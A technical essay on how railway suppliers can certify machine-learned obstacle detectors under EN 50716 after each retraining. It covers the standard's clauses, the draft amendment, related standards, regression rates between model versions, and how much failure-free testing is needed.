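A supplier that must revalidate the complete system after each retraining first needs to know whether it may use a machine-learned perception model at all. EN 50716 covers this in Table A.3, which rates 19 software architecture techniques. Row 13, "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", has a dash at Basic Integrity and "NR" (not recommended) at SIL 1 to SIL 4.

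### What "not recommended" means

CENELEC's definitions of the symbols in Annex A do not support reading the row as a ban, though some readers take it for one. Critical Software's *AI in railway software*, which advertises a white paper by the company, states that Table A.3 "prohibits" machine learning in the architecture at any SIL.

| Symbol | Meaning | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|---|
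| M | Mandatory | Use the technique |
| HR | Highly recommended | Use it, or give a written rationale for the alternative |
| R | Recommended | Nothing specific; it can form part of a package of techniques |
| - | No recommendation for or against | Nothing specific |
| NR | Not recommended | Avoid it, or give a written rationale for using it |

There is no symbol for a forbidden technique. Using machine learning requires a rationale in the software quality assurance plan or in a document the plan refers to, just as leaving out a highly recommended technique does.

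The supplier does lose certainty that the assessor will accept its techniques. Notes to Table A.3 list approved combinations. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, for example, one consists of defensive programming, fully defined interfaces, a structured methodology and one more technique from a list. The assessor must accept an approved combination and checks only that the supplier applied it correctly. If the supplier justifies a different set, the assessor "may find this acceptable". The supplier must still justify the network even if the rest of the detector uses an approved combination. Two assessors could therefore follow the standard and reach opposite conclusions about the same network.

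EN 50716 does not list what the rationale must contain. Clause 4.9 requires the supplier to justify the effectiveness and suitability of any technique missing from the tables, and a supplier should expect to show at least as much for one that CENELEC advises against. Part of the argument can come from Annex C.3, which accepts that machine learning is useful for tasks that engineers cannot fully specify in truth tables and Boolean logic, such as recognising a person. The supplier must add evidence that it controls the network's errors, for example with a safety bag, which is an independent monitor that keeps the main system from acting unsafely. The validator must also confirm that the chosen techniques suit the integrity level.

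Most of the rationale concerns the technique rather than a particular set of weights, so the supplier can keep it after retraining. The supplier does need to recheck any figures in it that came from the old model, such as a miss rate.

EN 50128 had a narrower entry, "Artificial Intelligence – Fault Correction", with the same rankings. (An amendment published in Slovenia by SIST (2020) renamed the standard's lowest grade from SIL 0 to Basic Integrity.) An obstacle detector does not correct faults, so a supplier could argue that the old entry did not cover it, but the 2023 wording rules out that argument.

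The general standard IEC 61508 is less strict at SIL 1, its lowest safety integrity level. Milburn and Erskine (2019), writing on railway autonomy, report that it advises against artificial intelligence above SIL 1 but makes no recommendation at SIL 1. They also describe the railway standards as designed for mostly deterministic systems, whose output engineers can predict from the input. A perception model whose weights are fixed is also deterministic, but engineers cannot predict its output for a new image without running it.

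### The four challenges in Annex C.3

Annex C.3 gives CENELEC's reasons for caution. It lists four challenges and states that nobody can yet be confident of solving them with existing techniques or those under development. The annex is informative, so the challenges are not requirements, but an assessor could reasonably use them to examine the supplier's rationale.

The first is to ensure that the training data are complete and accurate enough. They must cover enough cases that the train is sufficiently unlikely to meet a situation they do not represent. Suppose a railway records 10,000 encounters with obstacles, and 50 kinds of obstacle appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that a future encounter will involve an unrecorded kind of obstacle at about 50 in 10,000, or one in 200. But if each train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours,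 a fleet running 500,000 hours a year would take 200 years to record those 10,000 encounters. Suppliers therefore have to stage or simulate many of their obstacle images, and the estimate then applies to those scenes instead of the railway.

The second challenge is verification. Engineers cannot read the structure of the trained software, so they do not know how much of its behaviour the tests have covered. They also cannot fill the gaps with static analysis, which looks for faults in a program without running it.

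The third is validation. A network is useful because it generalises to images nobody specified in advance, which also makes it hard to check that it has learned the right function. If most people in the training images are track workers in orange vests, the network may have learned to detect orange vests. It would then pass a test made of similar images but miss a child in a grey coat.

The fourth challenge is that the network is vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which a small change to a picture can completely change the network's answer. This is partly because the network has learned statistical correlations rather than causes.

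If the supplier only adds images when it retrains, its evidence about the old images still helps with the first challenge. The other three challenges concern the trained model, so the supplier must address them again in full for every new set of weights. CENELEC concludes that developers must overcome all four before machine learning can count as a viable technique within EN 50716, and that no generally recognised good practice has yet emerged.

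### Tracing requirements to weights

The traceability rules are a more serious obstacle than row 13, because a rationale does not satisfy them. Under clause 6.5.4.17, anything the supplier cannot adequately trace must not affect safety. An engineer cannot trace one weight among 20 million to the requirement "detect a standing adult at 300 metres", yet the weights together determine whether the train brakes. According to Annex C.3, machine learning does not break system requirements down into traceable components.

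The word "adequately" is open to interpretation. Programmers do not trace each machine instruction to a requirement, and a supplier could likewise treat the whole network as one software component. It would trace the requirement about standing adults to that component, to the training images of standing adults and to the tests that use different images of them. The comparison is imperfect because a compiler derives machine instructions from source code that people have traced and reviewed. The links to the images show that the supplier considered the requirement, but only the tests show whether the weights meet it.

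The only workable reading is probably that the network should be traced as a whole, but then any retraining counts as a change to the entire network.

### Draft amendment A1

CENELEC has begun to revise these passages, but the changes are broadly editorial. BSI, the British standards body, gives two reasons in its entry for the project, *NWIP EN 50716:2023/prA1 Railway Applications*: readers had misunderstood the provisions on artificial intelligence, and the working group saw no mature, widely accepted standards for verifying such systems that it could refer to or incorporate.

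CENELEC's draft, published in April 2026, states that the amendment "does not introduce new technical requirements". Row 13 keeps its rankings. Most of the new material is about artificial intelligence as a development tool, for example a language model that writes test cases. The revised Annex C.3 keeps the four challenges but drops a 2023 sentence saying that only industries without rigorous software verification had integrated machine learning into their products and processes.

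The draft also limits the techniques in Table A.3 to the architecture of functions that operate at run time. The table is "not directly applicable" to support tools or to the production of application data or source code. This makes it more attractive to classify weights as something other than software.

National bodies had until 26 June 2026 to respond to the enquiry, the first of two rounds of consultation. The standards seller iTeh lists the draft at the enquiry stage and gives 25 April 2027 as the publication date. Committees normally prepare the text for a formal vote next, as CEN-CENELEC's *Webinar for Standards Drafters* (2026) explains. A1 might be able to skip that vote under a rule that CEN plans for early 2027, described in *Improving the EN Development Process*. The rule would allow publication directly after a positive enquiry if the committee has considered all comments and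 agreed to make no technical changes. Until CENELEC publishes A1, the 2023 text applies unchanged.

### Weights as software

On the plainest reading, a weights file is part of the software, because the term "software" covers data. If so, Row 13, the traceability clause and the rules on modification all apply to each retrained release.

Even under this reading, the supplier can reuse some evidence after retraining. Annex C.3 treats the training algorithm, the program that defines the network and the platform that runs the trained network as conventional software engineering. If the supplier developed these parts under EN 50716 and has not changed them, much of the evidence about them still holds, including code reviews and unit tests. Earlier tests of how well the detector recognises obstacles do not carry over to the retrained network.

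Classifying weights as software makes clear which duties apply, but not how to fulfil all of them. The difficulty lies in the steps between the requirements and the finished file. Under EN 50716, a designer turns requirements into an architecture and component designs, and an implementer turns those into source code that people can read, understand and test. Nobody writes a component design that determines the weights. The supplier can document the network's structure and the training procedure instead, but a reviewer cannot find mistakes by comparing the weights with those documents, as they could with code.

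### Weights as application data

Clause 8 covers systems in which data adapt an approved program to each installation. One of CENELEC's examples is a door control unit whose data set how long it sounds a warning and how long it waits before closing the doors. Application data typically consist of parameter values or descriptions of external objects, and a model's weights are certainly parameter values.

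The supplier must write an application preparation plan that defines the process, the tools and the checks. One plan can cover a whole class of installations. For safety-related software, the supplier must also analyse how the preparation process could fail. Functional testing of the data is mandatory at every integrity level. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, checklists are mandatory too, and a formal proof that the data are correct is highly recommended.

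The supplier could gain a lot each time it retrains. It would have its program approved once and then prepare each new weights file under the existing plan, which is close to having the retraining procedure approved in advance. Row 13 would arguably not apply to producing the file, especially if CENELEC adopts A1. Clause 8.4.1.6 even allows the supplier to replace checks on the data with checks on the tools that produce them.

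Other requirements remove much of this gain. Validators and assessors must still audit each stage of data preparation, although software at Basic Integrity needs no assessment. Clause 8.4.7.4 applies the maintenance rules of clause 9.2 to all application data, so each new file needs the same impact analysis, revalidation and reassessment as a change to the program.

Weights also differ in kind from ordinary application data. One objective of clause 8 is to derive the data correctly from the installation. A surveyor can walk along the line and check that a signal stands where the data place it, but no fact about the railway shows that a particular weight should be 0.031. The door program also has defined behaviour before anyone enters the warning time, whereas a network with arbitrary weights produces meaningless output, so an assessor has nothing useful to approve until the weights are in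 place.

Clause 8 lets data implement the signalling principles of an interlocking, the system that prevents conflicting routes, so a defender of this reading could reply that it allows data to shape behaviour extensively. A note to clause 8.1.1 largely answers this argument. It describes application software as software that determines the system's desired response to its inputs, and subjects it to the same requirements as any other software. A perception model's weights determine whether an image leads to the response "obstacle", so they are more like application software than like a table of door timings.

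The clause does suit other data that an obstacle detector uses, such as the camera's mounting height and the map of signal posts along the line. If the supplier keeps these in separate files, it can change them without retraining the network.

### Weights as the output of a tool

The third reading starts from the training pipeline, the programs that turn labelled images into weights. EN 50716 divides development tools into three classes. The pipeline clearly belongs in the strictest, T3, which covers tools such as compilers whose output can contribute to the executable code or its data.

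Under clause 6.7, a supplier working at SIL 1 to SIL 4 must identify which failures a T3 tool could introduce into its output and how to avoid or handle them. The supplier needs a specification or manual for the tool, and evidence that the output conforms to the output's specification or that failures in the output are detected. The evidence can come from a history of successful use, from validating the tool or from comparing two different tools, among other methods. The supplier must justify each new version of the tool, but can run the same version on new input without a new justification.

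That last point would help with retraining. A supplier does not revalidate its compiler each time a programmer edits the source code. By analogy, it could validate the pipeline once and then feed it new images. Annex C.2's guidance on modelling offers a precedent. If a tool generates source code from a model and nobody edits or analyses that code afterwards, rules such as those on readability apply to the model instead. The labelled data set would take the model's place, and people can at least inspect images and labels.

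But the specification for a compiler's output is the same for every program, namely that the machine code must do what the source code prescribes. For a training pipeline, the supplier could specify that the weights must reduce the average error on the training images below some value. Engineers can easily verify this, but it does not show that the train will stop for a person. If the supplier instead specifies that the weights must make the network recognise people, it can only check the pipeline's output by testing every new network.

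If a supplier cannot trust its compiler, CENELEC requires tests, checks and analyses to show that the compiled code is correct to the extent the integrity level requires. The supplier must repeat all of them if it compiles again. Retraining is equivalent to compiling again, so on this reading the supplier must also repeat them after each retraining. Comparing the results of two training pipelines does not help much either. Two training runs that start from different random numbers normally end with different weights even if both networks work well, so comparing the files shows nothing, and comparing the networks' answers is another form of testing.

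The pipeline is a T3 tool however the supplier classifies its output, so clause 6.7 applies as well as the rules for software. A1 would add sensible advice to record the versions of any changing data sets or outside services a tool relies on, so that the supplier can reproduce the result years later. The soundest classification is therefore to treat the weights as software, the pipeline as a T3 tool, and only the settings for a particular train or line as application data. This classification does not give a retrained model an easier route to certification.

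### Combining the railway standards with UL 4600

If EN 50716 does not explain how to verify a perception model, a supplier can look for a standard that does. *Standardisation Consideration for Autonomous Train Control* (Peleska, Haxthausen and Lecomte, 2022) proposes ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard, first published in 2020, for evaluating autonomous products. UL 4600 gives guidance on the safety case for the whole chain from sensing to action, including the parts that use machine learning.

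The proposal is a thought experiment for freight trains and metros running on today's infrastructure in open surroundings. It starts with a hazard analysis of the autonomous functions. The supplier then describes the operational domain, including scenery, weather, lighting and obstacles, which also defines the scope of the system tests. Each stage of the chain is then examined. Sensing, planning, prediction, control and actuation use conventional designs, so the CENELEC standards are enough for them. For perception, the method comes from UL 4600. The supplier must show that the rates of missed obstacles and false alarms are acceptable, that the test data are sufficiently independent of the training data, and that small disturbances do not upset the result.

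This division would suit a retrained release, because the supplier could keep the hazard analysis and the description of the operational domain and would repeat the work on perception. The results could also go into the rationale that row 13 requires.

Peleska and colleagues conclude that certification on this basis "seems feasible" for slow freight trains and metros. They add that feasibility depends strongly on a conservative architecture, in which a second detector using conventional image processing runs beside the network and the system takes the safer of the two answers. Their evaluation was qualitative. They still needed to show that the two detectors fail independently, and to bound the probability of a wrong classification with high confidence. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023), which describes their proposal as related work, aims to help with verification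 under UL 4600 but calls full certification "currently out of reach".

There are good reasons not to rely on UL 4600 alone. EN 50716 does not refer to it, so an assessor need not accept a claim of conformity with it. As an American standard, it also cannot give the presumption of conformity with EU law that a harmonised European standard can. Its developers wrote it mainly for self-driving road vehicles, and it sets no pass mark for a miss rate, so the railway and its authorities must still decide what rate is acceptable. Several years after UL 4600 appeared, the working group behind A1 knew of no mature, widely accepted standard to adopt. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) warns more generally that many of the standards on autonomy and related fields "are never used by any regulator".

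These objections are much stronger against using UL 4600 as a basis for approval than against using it as a source of methods, because clause 4.9 lets a supplier justify techniques from anywhere. In the proposal for trains, much of the safety argument also depends on the second detector, which a supplier could build without UL 4600.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and artificial intelligence, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2024) adopts unchanged. The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods to achieve the necessary properties, and developers can find them. For Class III, no sufficient set of methods is known. The report also grades uses of AI by their effect on safety, and an obstacle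 detector that triggers a train's brakes falls in the most demanding group.

A supplier could base its row 13 rationale on this scheme, arguing that its perception model belongs to Class II and naming the additional methods. It would have to address Annex C.3, which comes close to placing machine learning in Class III.

A technical report sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, already covers road vehicles. A railway supplier can use methods from either, but until CENELEC writes such methods into EN 50716, the supplier must justify them to its assessor case by case, as with UL 4600.

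## What changes when a model is retrained?

A supplier must reapply the methods it justified to its assessor each time it produces a new version of the perception model. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* gives three reasons to expect new versions: the model makes mistakes in service, its surroundings change, or new legislation requires extra test cases. According to the same paper, conventional railway software is updated only every several months or years because reassessment takes so long. How much of the old evidence a supplier can keep depends on what it changed.

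### Four kinds of change

| Change | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed | Starting weights, order of the images, random alterations to them | Images, labels, network structure, training method |
| Added or relabelled data | Images or labels | Network structure, training method, and the seed if the supplier fixes it |
| New architecture or training method | The network's structure or the way it learns | Images and labels |
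| Recompiled or compressed for new hardware | The program that runs the network, or the precision of the stored weights | Images, labels and the training run |

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. Training needs random numbers to set the starting weights, shuffle the images, and flip or crop copies of them for variety. *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?* (2026) names the shuffling and the flipping or cropping as sources of variation in YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors.

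Updates often combine these changes. A supplier might add autumn images, move to a larger network and compress the result for a new onboard computer. If the new version misses a person the old one detected, the supplier cannot tell which change was responsible unless it also trains and tests versions with only some of the changes.

The last row of the table covers a model that is recompiled or compressed without being retrained. Recompiling keeps every weight but may change the order in which the processor adds numbers. Computers round after each step, so the order can change the result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Compression rounds the weights themselves. If eight bits cover the range from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart.

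In this case the supplier can at least describe where behaviour might change. Suppose the network gives each image x a score s(x) and reports an obstacle when the score exceeds a threshold t. If the new version never moves a score by more than δ, its answer can differ only for images where

|s(x) − t| ≤ δ.

After recompiling, δ is usually tiny. After compression, the supplier can measure it on test images, but other images may exceed it. The supplier can't safely ignore either change. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) found that rounding order added variation both during training and when a network was in use. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, point to a 2025 competition in which the same mathematical check of a network could give different results on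 different hardware. The supplier has no useful δ for the other three kinds of change.

### Why comparing the weights does not help

At each training step, the program changes every weight wⱼ according to its effect on the average error L:

wⱼ ← wⱼ − η · ∂L/∂wⱼ,

where η sets the size of the step. Nearly every weight has some effect on L. A new image of wet leaves therefore also shifts weights that the network uses for dry track in July. The next step starts from the shifted weights, so the difference carries over into every later step.

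Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that changing a single bit in the starting weights led to vastly different final weights. In a stricter test, reported in *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network, altered the copy slightly, and trained both on the same images in the same order with all other randomness removed. Altering one weight at the start made the two networks diverge. The same alterations had much less effect when made after only 0.5 per cent of the training.

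Comparing the old and new weights files does not show which scenes the new model handles differently. Some differences have no effect. If two neurons in a layer swap places along with all their connections, the file changes but the output stays the same for every image. Kwok and colleagues tried to undo such swaps before comparing their networks, but the gap between the two networks remained, which suggests that they had learned different functions.

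After retraining, the impact analysis has to treat the whole model as changed and then examine everything that uses its output, because nobody assigned some weights to detecting people and others to handling fog.

Retraining a perception model can severely disrupt another learned component that reads its internal numbers. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, trained a driving system's perception twice, changing only the random starting weights. The two versions mapped the surroundings almost equally well, scoring 0.593 and 0.586. When the researchers connected the second version to the driving module trained with the first, the driving score in simulation fell from 98.58 to 34.91.

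A small adapter between the two parts raised the score again to 96.00 or more. After a change of sensors, fitting an adapter took 0.91 hours, compared with 22.18 hours for retraining the driving module. But an adapter is one more learned part that the supplier would have to justify. A railway detector that passes on only plain statements, such as "obstacle at 180 metres", avoids this failure because the meaning of its output stays fixed. That is a good reason to design the interface this way before the first release.

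### Counting regressions

A supplier that cannot read the changes from the weights has to run both versions on the same test cases. The regression rate is the share of cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong:

R = (number of cases with old right and new wrong) / (number of all cases).

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls this the negative flip rate, and most later work uses that name. Suppose a supplier tests two versions of a detector on 10,000 scenes. The old version misses 100 of them. The new version gets 50 of those right but misses 40 that the old one got right.

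| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,860 | 40 | 9,900 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 9,910 | 90 | 10,000 |

Misses fall from 100 to 90, but 40 scenes get worse, a regression rate of 0.4 per cent. A report that gives only the totals leaves out those 40 scenes. They might be scattered at random, or they might all show people in fog. If they all show people in fog, the old speed limit for fog may no longer be safe.

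A new seed alone could produce numbers similar to the 50 fixes and 40 regressions, so they may not be due to the new training images. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) cites earlier findings that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. When a network only has to decide whether there is an obstacle, two networks disagree only if exactly one of them is wrong. At an error rate of 1 per cent, two training runs on identical data would therefore disagree on about 100 of the 10,000 scenes, with roughly 50 regressions and 50 fixes. The findings come from standard image collections and may not hold for rare obstacles, but they give the supplier a baseline. To learn whether the new images helped, the supplier would have to train several models with them and several without.

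When two versions of a detector are compared, the test cases should be individual objects rather than whole images. Nagao and Machida (2026) show why in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, although they compare detectors that run side by side. Suppose an image contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. The old model finds the person and the bicycle, and the new one finds the bicycle and the dog. If an image counts as correct only when the model finds everything in it, both versions fail and the comparison records no regression, even though the new model no longer detects the person. The comparison should also include new false alarms.

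### How much training runs vary

Researchers usually measure detectors by average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects how many objects the detector finds, how many false alarms it raises and how well its boxes fit. With plenty of data, this score barely depends on the random seed used in training. *Order Matters* (2026) trained four detectors three times each on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and found a standard deviation between runs of only 0.06 to 0.15 points. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) reports a score of 51.46 with a spread of 0.82 points over five seeds.

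Results are much less stable when data sets are small. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapts a pre-trained model using few examples, and the standard deviation over three seeds averaged 28 per cent of the mean score. On pictures of lacrosse, the three scores were 24.10, 11.02 and 13.24. Relative differences look larger when scores are low, so a mature railway detector should vary less. But suppliers have few real images of people and obstacles on main lines, so the COCO results are probably too optimistic for those classes.

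Performance on rare classes can also change a lot between training runs when the overall score barely moves. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026) trained a small YOLO detector with five random seeds. The best run's overall score was only 1.08 points above the five-run average. For the disease with the fewest test examples (117), the relative gap between the best and worst runs was 15.5 per cent. On a railway, the rare class might be people in wheelchairs, so a supplier should report results for each safety-relevant class separately.

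Jordan trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed. The networks classified one test image correctly in 36.2 per cent of the runs and another in 60.7 per cent. Getting the first image right had almost no bearing on getting the second right. Because such errors largely cancel out, the networks were nearly equal in overall quality. Jordan estimates that their accuracy on unlimited new images of the same kind would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 percentage points.

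This should reassure a supplier who worries that retraining might produce a much worse model by bad luck. But under these conditions, a supplier also gains almost nothing by training many models and releasing the best one. The quarter of Jordan's networks that did best on one half of the test images beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

That reassurance holds only while new images resemble the training images. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) explains that models with similar scores in development can behave very differently on unfamiliar data, a problem called underspecification. Many different sets of weights fit the training data and achieve an acceptable test score, and chance determines which one a training run finds.

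Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The standard deviation of their estimated accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points, more than seven times as much, on sketches of the same kinds of object. Retrained versions of a train's perception model may likewise differ more in the first heavy snow of the year than in ordinary conditions.

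Le and Cao found that networks with nearly equal accuracy can differ widely in how often their robustness can be proved. They trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, and stopped each when it reached 99.4 per cent accuracy. They then took 100 images per network and tried to prove that no small change to the pixels could alter the answer. Accuracy varied by a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At one size of pixel change, the share of images with a successful proof averaged 54.3 per cent and varied by 28.9 points. On a second task, spotting frost on Mars, the largest spread was 11.8 points. Each proof had a five-minute limit, so part of this variation may reflect how hard the networks were to analyse rather than how fragile they were. Even so, a supplier could not reuse such a proof for the next set of weights.

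Le and Cao also object to training several networks and keeping the one with the best proofs, because this treats the random seed as a setting to tune. The objection is weaker for a safety case, which concerns one particular model. But a supplier that chose a network this way would need fresh images for the final test. On the Mars task, a network's result on one half of the images was sometimes a poor predictor of its result on the other half.

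Underspecification can decide whether a model passes a legal test. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a study that repeated training with the same software seed and training examples. Measures of fairness between groups of people differed by up to 12.6 per cent, enough for one model to meet a US legal threshold while another failed it. A supplier whose model only just meets a safety threshold should likewise expect that retraining could make it fail.

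### Regressions after real updates

Changing the data or the network adds to the variation caused by the random seed. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained pairs of networks on random resamples of the same data for nine chemistry tasks. Within a pair, accuracy differed by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average, but the two networks gave different predictions for 8.0 to 21.8 per cent of the test molecules. A railway supplier would probably see lower figures, because the training sets had fewer than 5,000 molecules and two resamples shared about 40 per cent of them, whereas a supplier that adds autumn images keeps all its old images.

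*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that a new architecture trained on the same data can make fewer errors overall but still fail on samples the old one got right, and that it can also be less resistant to manipulated images.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of upgrading an image classifier. The old network had 18 layers and was trained on half the ImageNet classes; the new one had 50 layers and was trained on all of them. On the classes they shared, the error rate fell from 25.55 to 22.32 per cent, but 6.14 per cent of the images went from right to wrong, while about 9.4 per cent went from wrong to right. When the researchers added the classes but kept the 18-layer network, 9.15 per cent went from right to wrong. Doubling the number of classes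 and training from scratch is a more drastic change than most railway updates would be.

Studies of other kinds of model show the same pattern. *Alteron* (2026) compared four successive versions of text classifiers. In 81 comparisons it flagged 16 regressions, of which 11 were serious enough to block a release. Some retrained versions were more accurate on the original texts but less robust to superficial changes in them. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests models that predict how a scene will develop, describes a revision that changed 11 test results. Eight switched between correct in every test configuration and wrong in every one, so they were not borderline cases. Neither study covers obstacle detectors, and published regression rates mostly concern classification, so a railway supplier has to measure the rate for its own detector.

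### Partial remedies and their costs

**Fixed seeds and deterministic training.** Fixing the seed removes only some of the variation between training runs. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020), researchers trained an image network 50 times with the same seeds and 50 times with different ones. The same-seed runs still differed because graphics processors add many numbers in parallel and in no fixed order. *Engineering the Neural Automatic Passenger Counter* (2022) attributes about 74 per cent of the variation in accuracy to the processors, and adds that deterministic training on them has since become possible. In the 2024 study of rounding order, 1,000 runs produced 1,000 different sets of weights. Forcing a fixed order of operations prevents this but slows training, which took 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18 for the small network in that study.

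**Penalising regressions.** The supplier can add a term to the training error that grows as the new model departs from the old one, with extra weight on images that the old model got right. Ricci and colleagues combine this with a correction that favours the old classes and with guidance from a second new network. For the upgrade to 50 layers, their method cut the regression rate, the share of all answers that are newly wrong, from 6.14 to 3.49 per cent and also lowered the overall error. The method requires an extra training run and careful tuning. With the 18-layer network, the variant that reduced regressions most raised the error over all classes from 32.88 to 34.12 per cent.

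**Averaging several networks.** Prastalo and Jablonka cut disagreement between retrainings by 40 to 54 per cent by averaging networks trained on different resamples of the data. Averaging networks trained on the same data did not help reliably. Five networks need about five times the computation, both in training and on board. Prastalo and Jablonka also found that one extra training run, which needs less computation, can help testers find where the model is unstable. Reviewing the 30 per cent of cases identified as least stable this way caught 58 to 100 per cent of the changed answers.

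Kwok and colleagues found that training from a pre-trained network was usually far more stable than training from random weights, although this depended on the task. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) warns that retraining a pre-trained model on old and new data together still causes many regressions, and proposes blending the old and new weights. A blend closer to the old model is likely to keep more of that model's faults.

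**Updating only part of the network.** A supplier can freeze most layers and retrain the rest. This saves computation, but the changes can affect any image, because every image still passes through the retrained layers. When Ricci and colleagues retrained only the final layer of a large image network to add new classes, 7.08 per cent of the images from the old classes were newly misclassified. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, 2025) adapted a technique for repairing trained networks and suppressed regressions for one chosen class of car images. A railway supplier might protect the class "person" in this way, but would have to check every other class.

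Only conventional code can strictly limit the conditions in which a partial update changes the system's behaviour. For example, the supplier could keep the old network and add a second one that runs only when a rain sensor reports wet conditions. On dry days the train would behave exactly as before, as long as the sensor worked. The supplier would have to test and maintain both networks, and analyse how the switch between them could fail.

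### Reproducing a model and predicting its behaviour

With deterministic training, the same data, code, seed and hardware give the same weights, so a supplier can reproduce a model. This is useful in a safety case because an assessor can confirm that the weights came from the declared images, and investigators can rebuild the model after an accident. Engineers can also repeat a training run with one deliberate change and know that nothing else differed.

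Deterministic training does not let a supplier predict, before testing, how a model will respond to a new scene or how an extra thousand images will change it. The twin networks of Kwok and colleagues were fully reproducible, yet altering one weight made them diverge. A fixed seed helps even less once the data change, because shuffling 10,001 images generally produces a different order from shuffling 10,000, and almost every training step then differs. A supplier can therefore meet the requirement in EN 50716 to reproduce each release and still have no grounds for testing only part of the model after retraining.

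## How much testing does a retrained model need?

A supplier that cannot limit the effects of retraining has to test the whole model again. The number of tests it needs depends on the miss rate it wants to demonstrate and how much new information each test adds.

### No misses in n encounters

Let an encounter be one meeting between the train and one obstacle, from the moment the obstacle comes into view until the train passes it or stops. Suppose the model misses each obstacle with the same unknown probability p, independently of all the others. The chance of seeing no miss in n encounters is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After a test without misses, the supplier can reject, with 95 per cent confidence, every value of p that would have made this result less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value it cannot reject satisfies

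(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

p ≈ 3/n.

To show that a model misses fewer than one obstacle in 10,000, the supplier therefore needs about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the supplier then needs about 47,000 encounters.

This test also fails many good models. A model that misses one obstacle in 20,000 is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses power analysis, which sets the number of tests so that bad models rarely pass and good ones rarely fail. Suppose the supplier wants this model to pass four times out of five, while a model exactly at the limit passes only one time in 20. The standard formula then gives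 about 200,000 encounters, of which the model may miss about a dozen.

### Why video frames do not count separately

Each additional frame from the same encounter adds little new information, as in the earlier example of the 30 video clips. If a person's coat blends into the background in one image, it probably does in the next.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If n images come in groups of m and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the images are worth about

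n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 30,000 images from 300 encounters and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 594. The bound on the miss rate rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 200.

Engineers can make the same mistake when they convert a miss rate per image into one per obstacle. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) sets out this conversion for a sign detector in aviation, which confirms a sign only after a minimum number of hits. Suppose a railway detector needs hits in at least five of ten images and misses the obstacle in 10 per cent of images. If the misses are independent from image to image, it fails to confirm about one obstacle in 6,800. If it instead misses the same tenth of obstacles in every image and always detects the rest, its miss rate per image is still 10 per cent, but it fails to confirm one obstacle in ten.

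Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count a classifier's decisions instead of its camera samples, and warn that even successive decisions are at best approximately independent. Counting whole encounters is safer, though ten encounters with the same track gang on the same morning are still not fully independent.

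If an assessor doubts that the tests are independent, further failure-free tests can eventually lower the confidence the assessor can safely claim, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). A very long run of successes may come from reliable software or from tests that keep repeating one another.

### Failure-free hours

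The calculation for failures per hour is nearly the same. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), so after T hours without a dangerous failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that λ is below about 3/T. The table assumes that each train runs 5,000 hours a year.

| Rate to rule out | Failure-free hours | With 1,000 trains | With 100 trains |
|---|---|---|---|
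| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 3 weeks | 7 months |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 7 months | 6 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 6 years | 60 years |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 60 years | 600 years |

The last row shows the upper limit for SIL 4. A supplier that retrains every three months can observe each model for 1.25 million hours across 1,000 trains before replacing it, which is enough to rule out a rate of about one failure in 400,000 hours.

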